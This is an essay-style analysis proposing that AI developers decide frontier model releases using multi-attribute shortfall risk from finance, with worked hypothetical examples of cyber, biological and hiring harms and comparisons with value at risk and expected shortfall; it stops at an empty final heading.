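# Multi-attribute shortfall risk as a criterion for releasing AI models

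## The release decision and the proposal

Shortfall risk is a measure from mathematical finance. It is the smallest amount of money that the holder of a risky position must set aside to make the position acceptable, given a function chosen in advance that assigns a severity to each size of loss. A multi-attribute version lets acceptability depend on something besides money, such as an environmental score. The measure could also serve as a release criterion for artificial intelligence, meaning a rule fixed in advance for when a developer may release a model and on what conditions. The criterion would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. One such model may write software, answer questions about viruses and sort job applications.

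### What a developer decides

A developer with a newly trained model must decide whether to release it, who gets access, and which safeguards to put around it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats these as parts of one deployment decision. The developer may keep the model for internal use, offer it on its own servers to selected customers or to everyone, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Once the weights are public, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

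OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows that a developer has options between releasing a model without restrictions and withholding it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse, and it planned to give the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. Two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model broadly, with automatic monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

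Anthropic splits access to a single underlying model by releasing it as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Such safeguards also hinder honest users. With the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic diverted queries on some topics to a less capable model. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would sometimes affect harmless requests (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

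Developers decide whether to release a model without knowing how much it would help an attacker. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A release criterion has to apply to a model together with a release plan, because the same weights can do more or less harm depending on how they are released. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk continuously, makes the general point that a model's risk can change with the conditions of deployment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a multiplier on expected harm. The multiplier equals 1 for public access through the developer's servers, is below 1 for restricted access and can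 exceed 1 for open weights.

### One decision, several harms

Any such plan applies to every harm at once. People who can use the model for coding can also use it for biology, unless a safeguard blocks that topic. Topic filters do not reduce bias in how the model ranks job applicants, because ranking applicants is a permitted use.

Developers already assess several dangers side by side. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a November release, has chapters on biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. Fairness is often covered elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues included bias in the 2025 edition of their report but left it out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability. This is a sensible way to divide up reports, but the same release exposes the public to all of these harms.

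If a developer sets a separate limit for each harm, a model might also come in just under every limit and still carry more total risk than the developer would have accepted. US rocket launches provide a precedent for a single limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how the industry replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Those hazards all injure or kill people, so their risks could be added without an exchange rate. But a cyber loss, a death and a wrongly refused job have no obvious common unit, and Ziosi and colleagues note that harms this different may seem incommensurable.

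### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. One way for a model to cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A risk threshold is defined by the probability and severity of harm. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

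Astra crossed the capability threshold, but OpenAI released it because it believed that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. This judgement about risk depends on who the attackers are, how good the defences are and how well the model's refusals hold. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Estimating the expected damage also requires knowing how many attackers will try and how much harm a successful attack would do.

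Capability thresholds are poorly suited to fairness. A model that wrongly rejects applicants has no dangerous capability for a test to detect. Ziosi and colleagues make the same point about risks to fundamental rights in general. A risk threshold could at least include such a harm, if someone can estimate it.

The main objection to risk thresholds of any kind is that the risk estimates may be unreliable. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, partly because a risk threshold can use the same unit for cyber and biological risks. But they found risk estimates for frontier AI too unreliable to settle a decision, so they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A criterion built on shortfall risk is a risk threshold, so their objection applies to it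 in full.

### An example with three harms

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. A developer is considering offering a model to the public through its own servers for one year. It draws up a harm profile, which lists each kind of harm the model could cause, with one uncertain quantity for each. Each entry counts only harm that would not have happened without the release.

| Harm | Usual outcome | Bad outcome | Bad outcome in money | Expected loss |
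|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber loss | $0.2bn (probability 0.95) | $5bn (0.05) | $5bn | $0.44bn |
| Deaths from a biological attack | 0 (0.999) | 10,000 (0.001) | $140bn | $0.14bn |
| People wrongly refused a job | 0 (0.8) | 50,000 (0.2) | $0.5bn | $0.10bn |
| Total | | | | $0.68bn |

Each harm is a random quantity, a number that nobody knows yet but whose possible values have probabilities. Those values and their probabilities form the quantity's probability distribution. The expected value is the sum of the possible values, each multiplied by its probability. The expected cyber loss is 0.95 × $0.2bn + 0.05 × $5bn = $0.44bn, roughly the average annual loss if the developer could repeat the same year many times. Expected deaths are 10, and expected wrongful refusals are 10,000.

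To add the three harms together, the example counts a death as $14m and a wrongful refusal as $10,000. These prices are illustrative, and whether anyone could defend them is a separate question. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, states severity in currency where a price exists and in other units where none does. It expressly makes no claim that harms outside the market can have a price.

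The one-year window is also a choice. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months because it matches the business cycle, but they point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. The harm from such a project would fall outside the window, even if the model had helped in the first month.

In the example the three harms are independent, meaning that learning one bad outcome has happened does not change the probability of the others. The probability of any combination of outcomes is therefore the product of their separate probabilities. These products give the distribution of the total loss, which is the sum of the three harms in money. The total loss is $0.2bn with probability 0.759, $0.7bn with probability 0.190, either $5bn or $5.5bn with probability 0.050, and between $140.2bn and $145.5bn with probability 0.001.

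Those last outcomes form the far tail of the distribution, where losses are very large and very improbable. They add little to the expected total. Deaths contribute $0.14bn, less than a third of what cyber losses contribute, although the bad biological outcome costs 28 times as much as the bad cyber outcome. Much of the work on AI risk, including *CENTRY* and the misuse models of Anterola and colleagues, nevertheless uses expected harm as its basic quantity. Suppose that one safeguard would halve the probability of the biological attack and another would halve the number of deaths. Either would cut expected deaths from 10 to 5, so a rule based on expected harm treats them as equally good. A developer that weights catastrophes more than in proportion to their size would prefer the second safeguard, and it needs a measure that can reflect that preference.

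Assuming that the harms are independent is convenient but may well be wrong, because one jailbreak could defeat both the cyber and the biological safeguards. If the attack with 10,000 deaths happened only in years that also had the $5bn cyber loss, the probability of both in the same year would be 0.001, twenty times the 0.00005 that independence implies. The expected total would still be $0.68bn, because it is the sum of the expected losses whether or not the harms are independent.

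### The proposal

Under the proposed criterion, a developer releases a model only if the available buffer is at least as large as the one that shortfall risk requires. A buffer is an amount set aside against losses, and a shortfall is the part of a loss that the buffer doesn't cover. In finance the buffer is cash, but it is much less clear what an AI developer could hold instead.

The developer in the example could set the buffer at the expected total loss of $0.68bn, but the loss would exceed that in about 24% of years. A buffer of $145.5bn would cover every outcome on the list, but requiring that much would rule out nearly any release. Shortfall risk offers an explicit way to choose between these extremes. The decision-maker first picks a loss function, an increasing function that usually gives large losses more than proportional weight, and then an acceptance level, the highest expected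 value of that function that it will tolerate. The required buffer is the smallest one that meets the acceptance level.

If the required buffer is larger than the available one, the developer can restrict access or strengthen safeguards, then estimate the harms again and repeat the comparison. Koessler and colleagues describe the same cycle in other industries' risk management. They also see an advantage in setting any limit beforehand, because it stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and with harms this uncertain it would have plenty of room to do so.

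This proposal applies a risk measure from finance to AI releases, and no AI developer or regulator is known to decide releases this way. The measure itself is well established. *Portfolio Optimization under Shortfall Risk Constraint* (2015) defines it as the smallest amount of capital that keeps the expected value of a loss function below a given level, and *Dual representations for systemic risk measures* (2016) credits the version for a single kind of loss to Föllmer and Schied (2002). *ESG Risk* (2025) extends it to assets with an environmental, social and governance side, using a utility function that includes more than money. There is no such backing for the steps that apply the measure to AI, which are converting a harm profile into a loss, choosing something to count as a buffer, and making the comparison a condition of release.

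*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that "risk" in finance may refer to uncertainty about returns, whereas safety engineers use it to mean the probability of an event and its consequences. Uncertainty about returns includes possible gains, but a harm profile lists only damage. The benefits of a release therefore have to be accounted for elsewhere, perhaps in how strict the acceptance level is.

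The closest published work to this proposal is *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which adapts a related family of financial risk measures to AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Its buffer is containment, meaning limits on what the agents can do. The standard financial assumption that an extra dollar of capital always offsets a dollar of loss does not carry over to containment. In the paper's results, the last unit of containment reduces harm by only about a tenth as much as the first.

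## How shortfall risk turns one kind of loss into a required buffer

Once every harm in the example has a price, the developer faces a single uncertain amount of money, the total loss L. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, showed how to turn such an amount into a required buffer. They worked with the value X of a financial position, which is the loss with its sign reversed (L = −X). In terms of the loss, their shortfall risk is the smallest m for which

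E[ℓ(L − m)] ≤ x0

where E stands for the expected value, ℓ for the loss function, m for the buffer and x0 for the acceptance level. The difference L − m is what remains of the loss after the buffer has paid out. It is negative when the buffer is larger than the loss.

### From loss function to buffer

The decision-maker first chooses ℓ, which must increase with the loss and be convex, so each extra dollar of loss adds at least as much severity as the dollar before. One of Föllmer and Schied's examples is a power function, which is zero when the buffer covers the loss and otherwise grows as, say, the square of the uncovered part. Another is the exponential function, which assigns some severity to every outcome, even one that the buffer covers.

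The acceptance level x0 must lie strictly inside the range of values that ℓ can take. For example, an exponential ℓ is always above zero, so no finite buffer could meet x0 = 0.

The decision-maker then calculates the expected severity without any buffer, E[ℓ(L)]. If it is at or below x0, the position is acceptable. If not, the decision-maker adds buffer, which lowers the severity of every outcome, until the expected severity falls to x0.

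### The exponential case

The exponential function makes trial and error unnecessary. Let ℓ(x) = exp(γx), where γ (gamma) is a positive number that controls how fast severity grows. The buffer then separates from the loss, because E[exp(γ(L − m))] equals exp(−γm) × E[exp(γL)]. With x0 = 1, solving for m gives

m = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γL)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. *Portfolio Optimization under Shortfall Risk Constraint* gives the formula for any other acceptance level, which subtracts ln x0 from the logarithm before dividing by γ.

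Setting x0 = 1 is practical because a model that cannot cause any harm then needs no buffer. With x0 = 0.5 and γ = 0.05 per $bn, the same model would need a buffer of $13.9bn. Fixing x0 at 1 leaves γ as the only number to choose.

At γ = 0.05, severity doubles with every $13.9bn of loss. A loss of zero has a severity of 1, and the $140bn biological outcome has a severity of about 1,097. Without a buffer, the expected severity of the total loss in the example is 2.16, so the release fails the test. A $10bn buffer lowers it to 1.31, and a $15bn buffer lowers it to 1.02. The release passes with a buffer of about $15.4bn.

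Most of this buffer covers one harm, the biological attack. Föllmer and Weber (2015) note in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that the exponential measure is additive for independent losses, so the developer can calculate a buffer for each harm and sum them. The biological attack requires $14.8bn, cyber losses $0.47bn and wrongful job refusals $0.10bn.

The sum is no longer valid if the harms depend on each other. Suppose again that the biological attack happens only in years with the $5bn cyber loss. The expected total loss is unchanged, but the required buffer rises from $15.4bn to $17.9bn because the worst losses now coincide.

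The exponential function also gives credit for unused buffer. In a year when the buffer more than covers the loss, severity is below 1, which allows severities above 1 in other years. The credit is small because severity cannot fall below zero. A good year can therefore offset at most 1, while a year with a biological attack has a severity in the hundreds even after the buffer has paid out. The credit may still seem strange, since the people harmed in a catastrophe get nothing from the years when the money stayed unspent. A decision-maker who doesn't want it can use the power function, but then loses the closed formula and the simple sum over harms.

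### How much depends on γ

With γ = 0.01, the required buffer is about $0.85bn. Raising γ to 0.05 makes it eighteen times larger, even though the model, the attackers and the probabilities stay the same. The table gives the buffer for a wider range of γ, in rounded billions of dollars.

| γ (per $bn) | Cyber loss | Biological attack | Wrongful refusals | Total buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
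| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 1.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 14.8 | 0.10 | 15.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 70.9 | 0.10 | 71.5 |
| Without limit | 5.0 | 140 | 0.5 | 145.5 |

The top and bottom rows follow from a general result in Föllmer and Weber's survey. The measure approaches the expected loss as γ approaches zero, and the worst possible loss as γ grows without limit.

Between these extremes, almost all the change in the buffer comes from the biological attack. Its contribution to expected severity is its probability times its severity, 0.001 × exp(140γ). When γ is small, this is negligible next to the 0.999 that comes from years without an attack. At γ = 0.049 the severity reaches 1,000, which offsets the 0.001 probability, and from there the buffer rises steeply towards the full $140bn. Because 0.05 lies at this turning point, small changes in γ matter. A developer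 with $5bn available would fail the test at γ = 0.05 and pass it at γ = 0.037, and few outsiders would have a strong view about which value is right.

The survey also gives a second formula for the same measure, which helps explain γ. In this formula, an opponent may replace the developer's probabilities with worse ones. The buffer is the highest value the opponent can reach for the expected loss minus a penalty for departing from the original probabilities. The penalty is 1/γ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. A larger γ makes the penalty smaller.

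For the biological attack at γ = 0.05, the opponent's best choice is to raise the probability from 0.1% to 52%. This raises the expected loss to $73.3bn, and subtracting the $58.5bn penalty leaves the same $14.8bn as before. At γ = 0.01, the opponent raises the probability only to 0.4%. A high γ can therefore express either a strong aversion to large losses or a strong distrust of the probability estimates, so a developer that has already made its estimates cautious may be adjusting for the same uncertainty twice.

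### What the properties of the measure mean for a release

Föllmer and Schied proved that shortfall risk is translation invariant, monotone and convex. Their work was about portfolios, so applying these properties to AI releases is an extrapolation.

Translation invariance means that adding a $1bn loss that is sure to occur raises the required buffer by $1bn, and that each dollar already set aside lowers the remaining requirement by a dollar. A developer that needs $15.4bn and has $10bn is $5.4bn short. This property lets Föllmer and Schied interpret the measure as a margin requirement, the deposit that makes a risky position acceptable. It assumes that the buffer pays out in full in every scenario, including the worst one.

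Monotonicity means that if one release plan does no more harm than another in every scenario, it never needs a larger buffer. Adding a safeguard that only reduces harm therefore can't make a developer fail the test. But a real safeguard may reduce harm in most scenarios and increase it in a few. For example, a cyber filter that stops attackers may also stop some defenders from repairing their systems. Monotonicity then doesn't determine whether the plan with the filter needs a larger buffer than the plan without it, so the developer has to calculate both buffers.

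Convexity means that a blend of two positions needs no more buffer than the weighted average of their separate requirements. Suppose two models each have an independent 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost $100bn if every customer used that model. At γ = 0.05, serving all customers with one model requires a buffer of $18.1bn. Giving each model half of the customers requires only $4.2bn, although the expected loss is $1bn either way. This assumes the damage is proportional to the number of customers, which may be true for a flaw in hiring software. But a biological attack needs only one capable user, so splitting the customers would do little to reduce the harm and would give that user two models to try.

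Föllmer and Schied deliberately left out a fourth property, that doubling a position doubles its risk. An earlier theory by Artzner and colleagues had required it, but Föllmer and Schied objected that risk may grow faster than size. In the example, doubling every harm would raise the buffer at γ = 0.05 from $15.4bn to $143bn.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks more often use other measures, such as value at risk. Value at risk at 1% is the smallest buffer that the loss has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. In the example it is $5.5bn, because the total loss has a 1.1% chance of exceeding $5bn but only a 0.1% chance of exceeding $5.5bn. Value at risk fits the formula for shortfall risk if x0 = 0.01 and the loss function jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the loss exceeds the buffer. This function is not convex, and it assigns the same severity to an uncovered loss of $1 as to one of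 $100bn.

As a result, value at risk does not depend on the size of rare catastrophes. If the biological attack killed a million people instead of 10,000, the value at risk would still be $5.5bn, but shortfall risk at γ = 0.05 would rise to $13.9 trillion. In *Measuring the Risk of Large Losses*, Giesecke, Schmidt and Weber (2015) criticise value at risk for ignoring the size of losses and call shortfall risk "less well known but superior".

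A value-at-risk test is also easy to pass if harms are assessed one at a time. For example, two independent harms of $10bn, each with a probability of 0.8%, need no buffer at the 1% level when assessed separately. Together they have a 1.6% chance of causing a loss, so the required buffer is $10bn.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. In the example, it is $19.0bn for the worst 1% of years, made up of the 0.1% with a biological attack and another 0.9% with a loss of $5.5bn. It is also called average value at risk, conditional value at risk and tail value at risk. Despite the similar name, it differs from shortfall risk in using neither a loss function nor an acceptance level. The term "shortfall risk" also varies in meaning, and Föllmer and Weber use it for the expected severity E[ℓ(L)] and call the buffer "utility-based shortfall risk".

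Expected shortfall is a more serious competitor to shortfall risk than value at risk is. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (Herdegen, Khan and Munari, 2024) examines whether a risk measure rejects every position that can lose money once the position is large enough. Value at risk and expected shortfall both generally fail this test, expected shortfall because it may let gains in some scenarios offset losses in others. But expected shortfall passes for positions that can only lose money, while value at risk still fails. A harm profile lists only losses, so this objection to expected shortfall does not apply.

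The example's two biological safeguards still compare differently under the two measures. Halving the probability of the attack would lower expected shortfall at 1% from $19.0bn to $12.3bn, and halving the number of deaths would lower it to $12.0bn. These results are close because expected shortfall averages the losses in the tail without giving extra weight to the largest. Shortfall risk at γ = 0.05 would fall from $15.4bn to $9.3bn with half the probability and to $1.2bn with half the deaths. A developer that gives catastrophes more than proportional weight therefore has a reason to prefer shortfall risk. For anyone else, expected shortfall is easier to explain and doesn't require choosing γ, although it still requires choosing how much of the tail to average.

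### Who chooses the numbers, and how outcomes can test them

In portfolio theory, γ represents the investor's own aversion to risk, which makes sense when investors bear their own losses. Capital rules protect other people, so Föllmer and Weber describe acceptability from the point of view of a supervising agency. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses expected shortfall, which has a percentile level instead of γ, and the committee chooses that level itself. The capital chapter of its *Internal models approach* sets it at the 97.5th percentile, meaning the worst 2.5% of cases, and requires banks to calibrate the measure to a period of market stress. National supervisors may be stricter. Most of the harm from an AI release would also fall on outsiders, which is a strong argument against letting the developer choose γ.

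Banks can check their loss forecasts because they observe a profit or loss on every trading day. Under the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks compare their daily value at risk at 1% with their results over the previous 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions, days when the loss exceeds the forecast. Up to four exceptions put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone and ten or more in a red zone. As exceptions accumulate, a multiplier in the capital calculation rises from 1.5 to 2, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

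This procedure tests the forecast of losses. Setting the capital requirement at the 97.5% level, or γ at 0.05 rather than 0.01, is a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and a record of losses cannot show whether it is right.

Föllmer and Weber explain that shortfall risk is elicitable, meaning that some scoring rule gives its best average score to the correct forecast, so past outcomes can be used to rank competing forecasts. Expected shortfall is not elicitable, although statisticians disagree about how much this matters for backtesting. Shortfall risk forecasts can also be checked directly, because the average of ℓ(L − m) over many periods should not be above x0.

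In the AI example, this check would take far too long. With the $15.4bn buffer, a year without a biological attack has a severity between 0.47 and 0.61, below the acceptance level of 1, while a year with an attack has a severity above 500. The average would settle near 1 only after many thousands of years, and until the first attack the buffer would look too large.

A short record is also weak evidence about the probability of an attack. The chance of ten years without an attack is 99% if the annual probability is 0.1%, and still 90% if it is 1%. The developer could not tell these cases apart, yet at γ = 0.05 the required biological buffer is $14.8bn in the first and $49.6bn in the second. The ten years would not be comparable either, since developers replace their models every few months and attackers learn. Forecasts of smaller, more frequent harms are easier to check. An auditor could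 compare forecast and actual wrongful refusals within a year, but wrongful refusals make up less than 1% of the required buffer.

Even with daily data, banks use their own models less than these methods might suggest. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the latest reform of the market-risk rules would probably increase their use only slightly. The Basel rules are stricter where a bank has too little data to model a particular risk. The bank must then base its capital on a stress scenario or, if it cannot produce one that the supervisor accepts, on the maximum possible loss. Applied to the biological attack in the example, the maximum-loss rule would require $140bn whatever the value of γ.

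## How a second attribute enters through a utility function

The calculations so far required a price for every harm, including $14m for a death. Investors face a milder version of this problem when they care about a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating as well as its returns. *An Axiomatic Risk-Reward Framework for Sustainable Investing* (2023) lists environmental and health risks among those that are hard to convert into money.

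Geissel and Knochenhauer's *ESG Risk* therefore treats the future rating as a separate random quantity S, alongside the financial value X. A utility function u(x, s) assigns one number to each combination of value and rating, with higher numbers for better combinations. Their risk measure is the smallest m for which

E[u(X + m, S)] ≥ 0

As before, the holder adds cash until the position is acceptable, which now means its expected utility is at least zero. A negative m is an amount the holder could withdraw.

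Without the rating, this is the shortfall risk of the previous section in different notation. The utility of a value x is the acceptance level minus the severity of the corresponding loss, x0 − ℓ(−x), so an expected severity of at most x0 is the same condition as an expected utility of at least zero. In the exponential case with x0 = 1, the utility of money can be written as

u1(x) = (1/γ)(1 − exp(−γx))

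For small amounts, u1(x) is close to x. It never exceeds 1/γ, however large x becomes, so cash can add only a limited amount of utility.

In an AI version, X could be the negative of the cyber loss, and S could be the number of deaths or of people wrongly refused a job. Utility would fall as S rises.

### Utility independence and the interaction constant

A utility function of two quantities could have almost any shape, so Geissel and Knochenhauer restrict it by assuming mutual utility independence, a concept from Keeney's *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971). Money is utility independent of the rating if the holder ranks financial gambles in the same order at every fixed rating. The independence is mutual if the holder also ranks gambles on the rating in the same order at every fixed amount of money.

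Suppose a regulator prefers a guaranteed cyber loss of $0.6bn to a 10% chance of losing $5bn. Under utility independence, the regulator must have the same preference whether there are no deaths that year or 10,000. This condition applies only to preferences, so cyber losses and deaths can have any statistical relationship.

Mutual utility independence holds exactly when the utility function can be written as

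u(x, s) = u1(x) + u2(s) + k·u1(x)·u2(s)

Here u1 values money alone, u2 values the rating alone, and k is the interaction constant. Geissel and Knochenhauer take this result from Keeney and Raiffa's textbook on decisions with multiple objectives. Grouping the terms differently gives

u(x, s) = (1 + k·u2(s))·u1(x) + u2(s)

A bad rating therefore lowers utility directly through u2(s) and changes the weight of money through the factor 1 + k·u2(s). As long as this factor is positive, the ranking of financial gambles stays the same.

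*Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) describes judgements of utility independence as "fairly natural and common". The assumption is less secure for AI harms. A country in the middle of an epidemic may be less able to absorb a large cyber loss, so its government might choose the certain $0.6bn loss that year but take the gamble in a normal year. No value of k can represent that change in preference. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, argues that the form may still be a good approximation when its assumptions do not hold exactly. He had tested it with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Her two attributes were the percentage of requested blood that was out of stock and the percentage that expired unused, and he found that her preferences satisfied utility independence.

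When k = 0, total utility is the sum of the utilities of money and rating. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, describe this as the absence of synergy between the attributes. Earlier work on sustainable investing used this additive form, but Geissel and Knochenhauer consider it too restrictive because the required buffer cannot depend on whether bad returns and bad ratings occur together.

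### A worked case

An invented example shows the effect of k. A position loses 5 with probability 0.1 and gains 1 otherwise, so its average value is 0.4. The utility of money is linear, u1(x) = x. The rating is bad with probability 0.1, and u2 is −2 when it is bad and 0 otherwise. If the rating did not matter, the holder could withdraw 0.4.

With k = 0, the expected utility is 0.4 + m − 0.2, so m is −0.2. The calculation uses only the two averages, so m is the same whether or not the bad outcomes coincide.

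With k = −0.5, the weight of money doubles when the rating is bad, since 1 + (−0.5)(−2) = 2. If the two bad outcomes always coincide, the utility is 2(m − 5) − 2, or 2m − 12, in the bad case and m + 1 in the good case. The expected utility is then 0.1(2m − 12) + 0.9(m + 1) = 1.1m − 0.3, so the holder has to add about 0.27 to bring it to zero. If the bad outcomes are independent, the holder can still withdraw 0.22.

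| k | Required m, bad outcomes independent | Required m, bad outcomes coincide |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.22 | +0.27 |
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | −0.18 | −0.78 |

In the bottom row, money has no weight when the rating is bad. If the bad outcomes coincide, the loss of 5 doesn't count and the holder can withdraw 0.78. This is more than the 0.4 the holder could withdraw if there were no rating, so adding another harm has made the position look safer.

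When k is not zero, assessing each harm separately can also lead to the wrong choice. In the position above, the bad outcomes coincide. A second position, in which the bad outcomes are independent and each has a probability of 0.11, is worse on both money and the rating. But at k = −0.5 its holder could withdraw 0.14, whereas the original position needs an extra 0.27. Ha and Haddawy (2013) give a similar example in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* and prove that a plan at least as good on every attribute is at least as good overall if the utility function is additive, or if the attributes are statistically independent under each plan. If two teams assess cyber and biological risk separately, one of these conditions would need to hold before they could combine their rankings of release plans.

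### Harms that compound need a negative k

In the worked case, the utility of both bad outcomes together is −5 − 2 + 10k. This is −12 at k = −0.5, −7 at k = 0 and −2 at k = +0.5. The combined utility is lower than the sum of the two separate utilities only when k is negative.

*A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking* (Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger, 2006) describes the same preference with a choice between two coin tosses. One toss always brings a single harm, either a loss of wealth or a loss of health. The other brings both harms or neither. A person who always prefers the first toss is "correlation averse", and a person is correlation averse exactly when the cross derivative of their utility function is zero or negative. The cross derivative measures how the value of an extra dollar changes as health improves. In Geissel and Knochenhauer's form it equals k·u1′(x)·u2′(s), which has the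 same sign as k because u1 and u2 are both increasing.

For an individual, the cross derivative can reasonably have either sign. Eeckhoudt and colleagues note that a sick person may value money more because it can improve their quality of life, or less because they are not well enough to enjoy it. They cite two analyses of injury data by Viscusi and Evans. The analysis of workplace injuries implied a positive cross derivative, while the analysis limited to minor injuries implied a negative one in almost all cases.

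*Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (Xie, Wu and Zou, 2026) discusses a more extreme possibility, in which one attribute at its worst level makes the other irrelevant. Such utility functions often appear in life-and-death decisions, where the attributes may be consumption and health. The worked case at k = +0.5 has this property, because money stops mattering when the rating is bad. That is reasonable for people deciding about their own deaths, since they will have no use for money afterwards. But a release decision affects a whole population, and the survivors of a biological attack would still suffer from a cyber loss. A negative k, or at most k = 0, therefore fits public decisions about AI harms better.

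Geissel and Knochenhauer nevertheless set k = 1 in their study of companies, so a financial loss has less weight when the company's rating is bad. A function that treats harms as compounding would need the opposite sign. *Unraveling the Trade-off between Sustainability and Returns* (2023), another utility analysis of sustainable investing, includes a risk-aversion condition that forbids positive cross derivatives, which would rule out k = 1.

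A developer that chooses a negative k should avoid counting the same interaction twice. If a cyberattack shuts down hospitals during an epidemic, the estimate of deaths should already include the additional deaths this causes. The constant k should reflect only how much worse a given cyber loss and a given number of deaths are together than apart.

Questions about preferences can help to set k. Ha and Haddawy describe a question that compares an outcome in which a single attribute is at its worst with a gamble in which everything goes well or everything goes badly. Suppose a regulator considers a cyber disaster alone as good as a 70% chance of neither disaster and a 30% chance of both, and a biological disaster alone as good as a 40% chance of neither and a 60% chance of both. The chances of neither, 70% and 40%, add up to more than 100%, so the regulator prefers a coin toss between the single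 disasters to a coin toss between both and neither. k is then negative by Keeney's rules, and is about −0.36 if utility runs from 0 for both disasters to 1 for neither. This number isn't comparable with the −0.5 in the worked case, because the size of k depends on the scale of the utility functions.

### More than two harms

For any k other than zero, the formula for two attributes is equivalent to a product, 1 + k·u = (1 + k·u1)(1 + k·u2). With three attributes the product gains another factor:

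1 + k·u = (1 + k·u1)(1 + k·u2)(1 + k·u3)

Keeney gives conditions for using this form or the additive one with three or more attributes. At least one attribute must be utility independent of the rest, and the trade-off between that attribute and each of the others must not depend on the levels of the remaining attributes. The decision-maker then only has to answer questions about one or two attributes at a time. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* sketches a six-attribute application to the development of Mexico City's airport.

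Multiplied out for three harms, the product has a term with k for each pair of harms and a term with k² for all three together, so the same k governs every interaction. If cyber losses and deaths compound, deaths and wrongful job refusals must compound too, although a developer may see no reason for this.

The multilinear form avoids this restriction by giving every combination of attributes its own constant, but the number of constants roughly doubles with each added attribute. Keeney reports that Yntema and Klem used this form with twenty US Air Force pilots to assess the safety of landings that differed in cloud-base height, visibility and remaining fuel. These three attributes required eight constants. Yntema and Klem compared the form's predictions with each pilot's choices in forty pairs of situations and found the results satisfactory. However, the pilots had much experience of landing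 in different conditions, and nobody has comparable experience of choosing between combinations of AI catastrophes.

### When more money or a better rating lowers utility

Utility should rise with money and with the rating, but it may not, even if u1 and u2 are both increasing functions. Geissel and Knochenhauer show that u rises with money at a given rating s only if 1 + k·u2(s) is not negative, and rises with the rating at a given amount of money x only if 1 + k·u1(x) is not negative.

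With a positive k, u1 must therefore never fall below −1/k, which limits how much a financial catastrophe can lower utility. Geissel and Knochenhauer consider such a cap undesirable and suggest that it may be better to let utility fall as the rating improves when financial losses are very large. This happens in the bottom row of the worked case, where k = +0.5 and the limit on u1 is −2. The loss of 5 is well below that limit, so a bad rating raises the position's utility.

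With a negative k, u1 must instead stay below a ceiling, which is 2 when k = −0.5. A position worth 4 then has a utility of 4 with a good rating and 6 with a bad one, so its holder would prefer the bad rating. Linear utility of money always has this problem at some amounts unless k = 0. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* gives the general result that a utility function without upper or lower bounds must either be additive or reverse some preferences.

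The ceiling is less of a problem when the outcomes are harms, because there are no profits to raise u1, although an unused buffer still counts as a gain. Exponential utility removes the problem entirely if k lies between −γ and 0, because u1 never exceeds 1/γ. At γ = 0.05 per $bn, the developer could choose any k from −0.05 to 0 without making a larger harm look better.

Geissel and Knochenhauer's measure is also convex in money if u is concave in money at every rating. This convexity rewards diversification. Geissel and Knochenhauer are less sure that a measure should be convex in the rating, since ESG exposures are harder to quantify, and they allow functions u2 that are not concave.

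### The premium and the penalty formula

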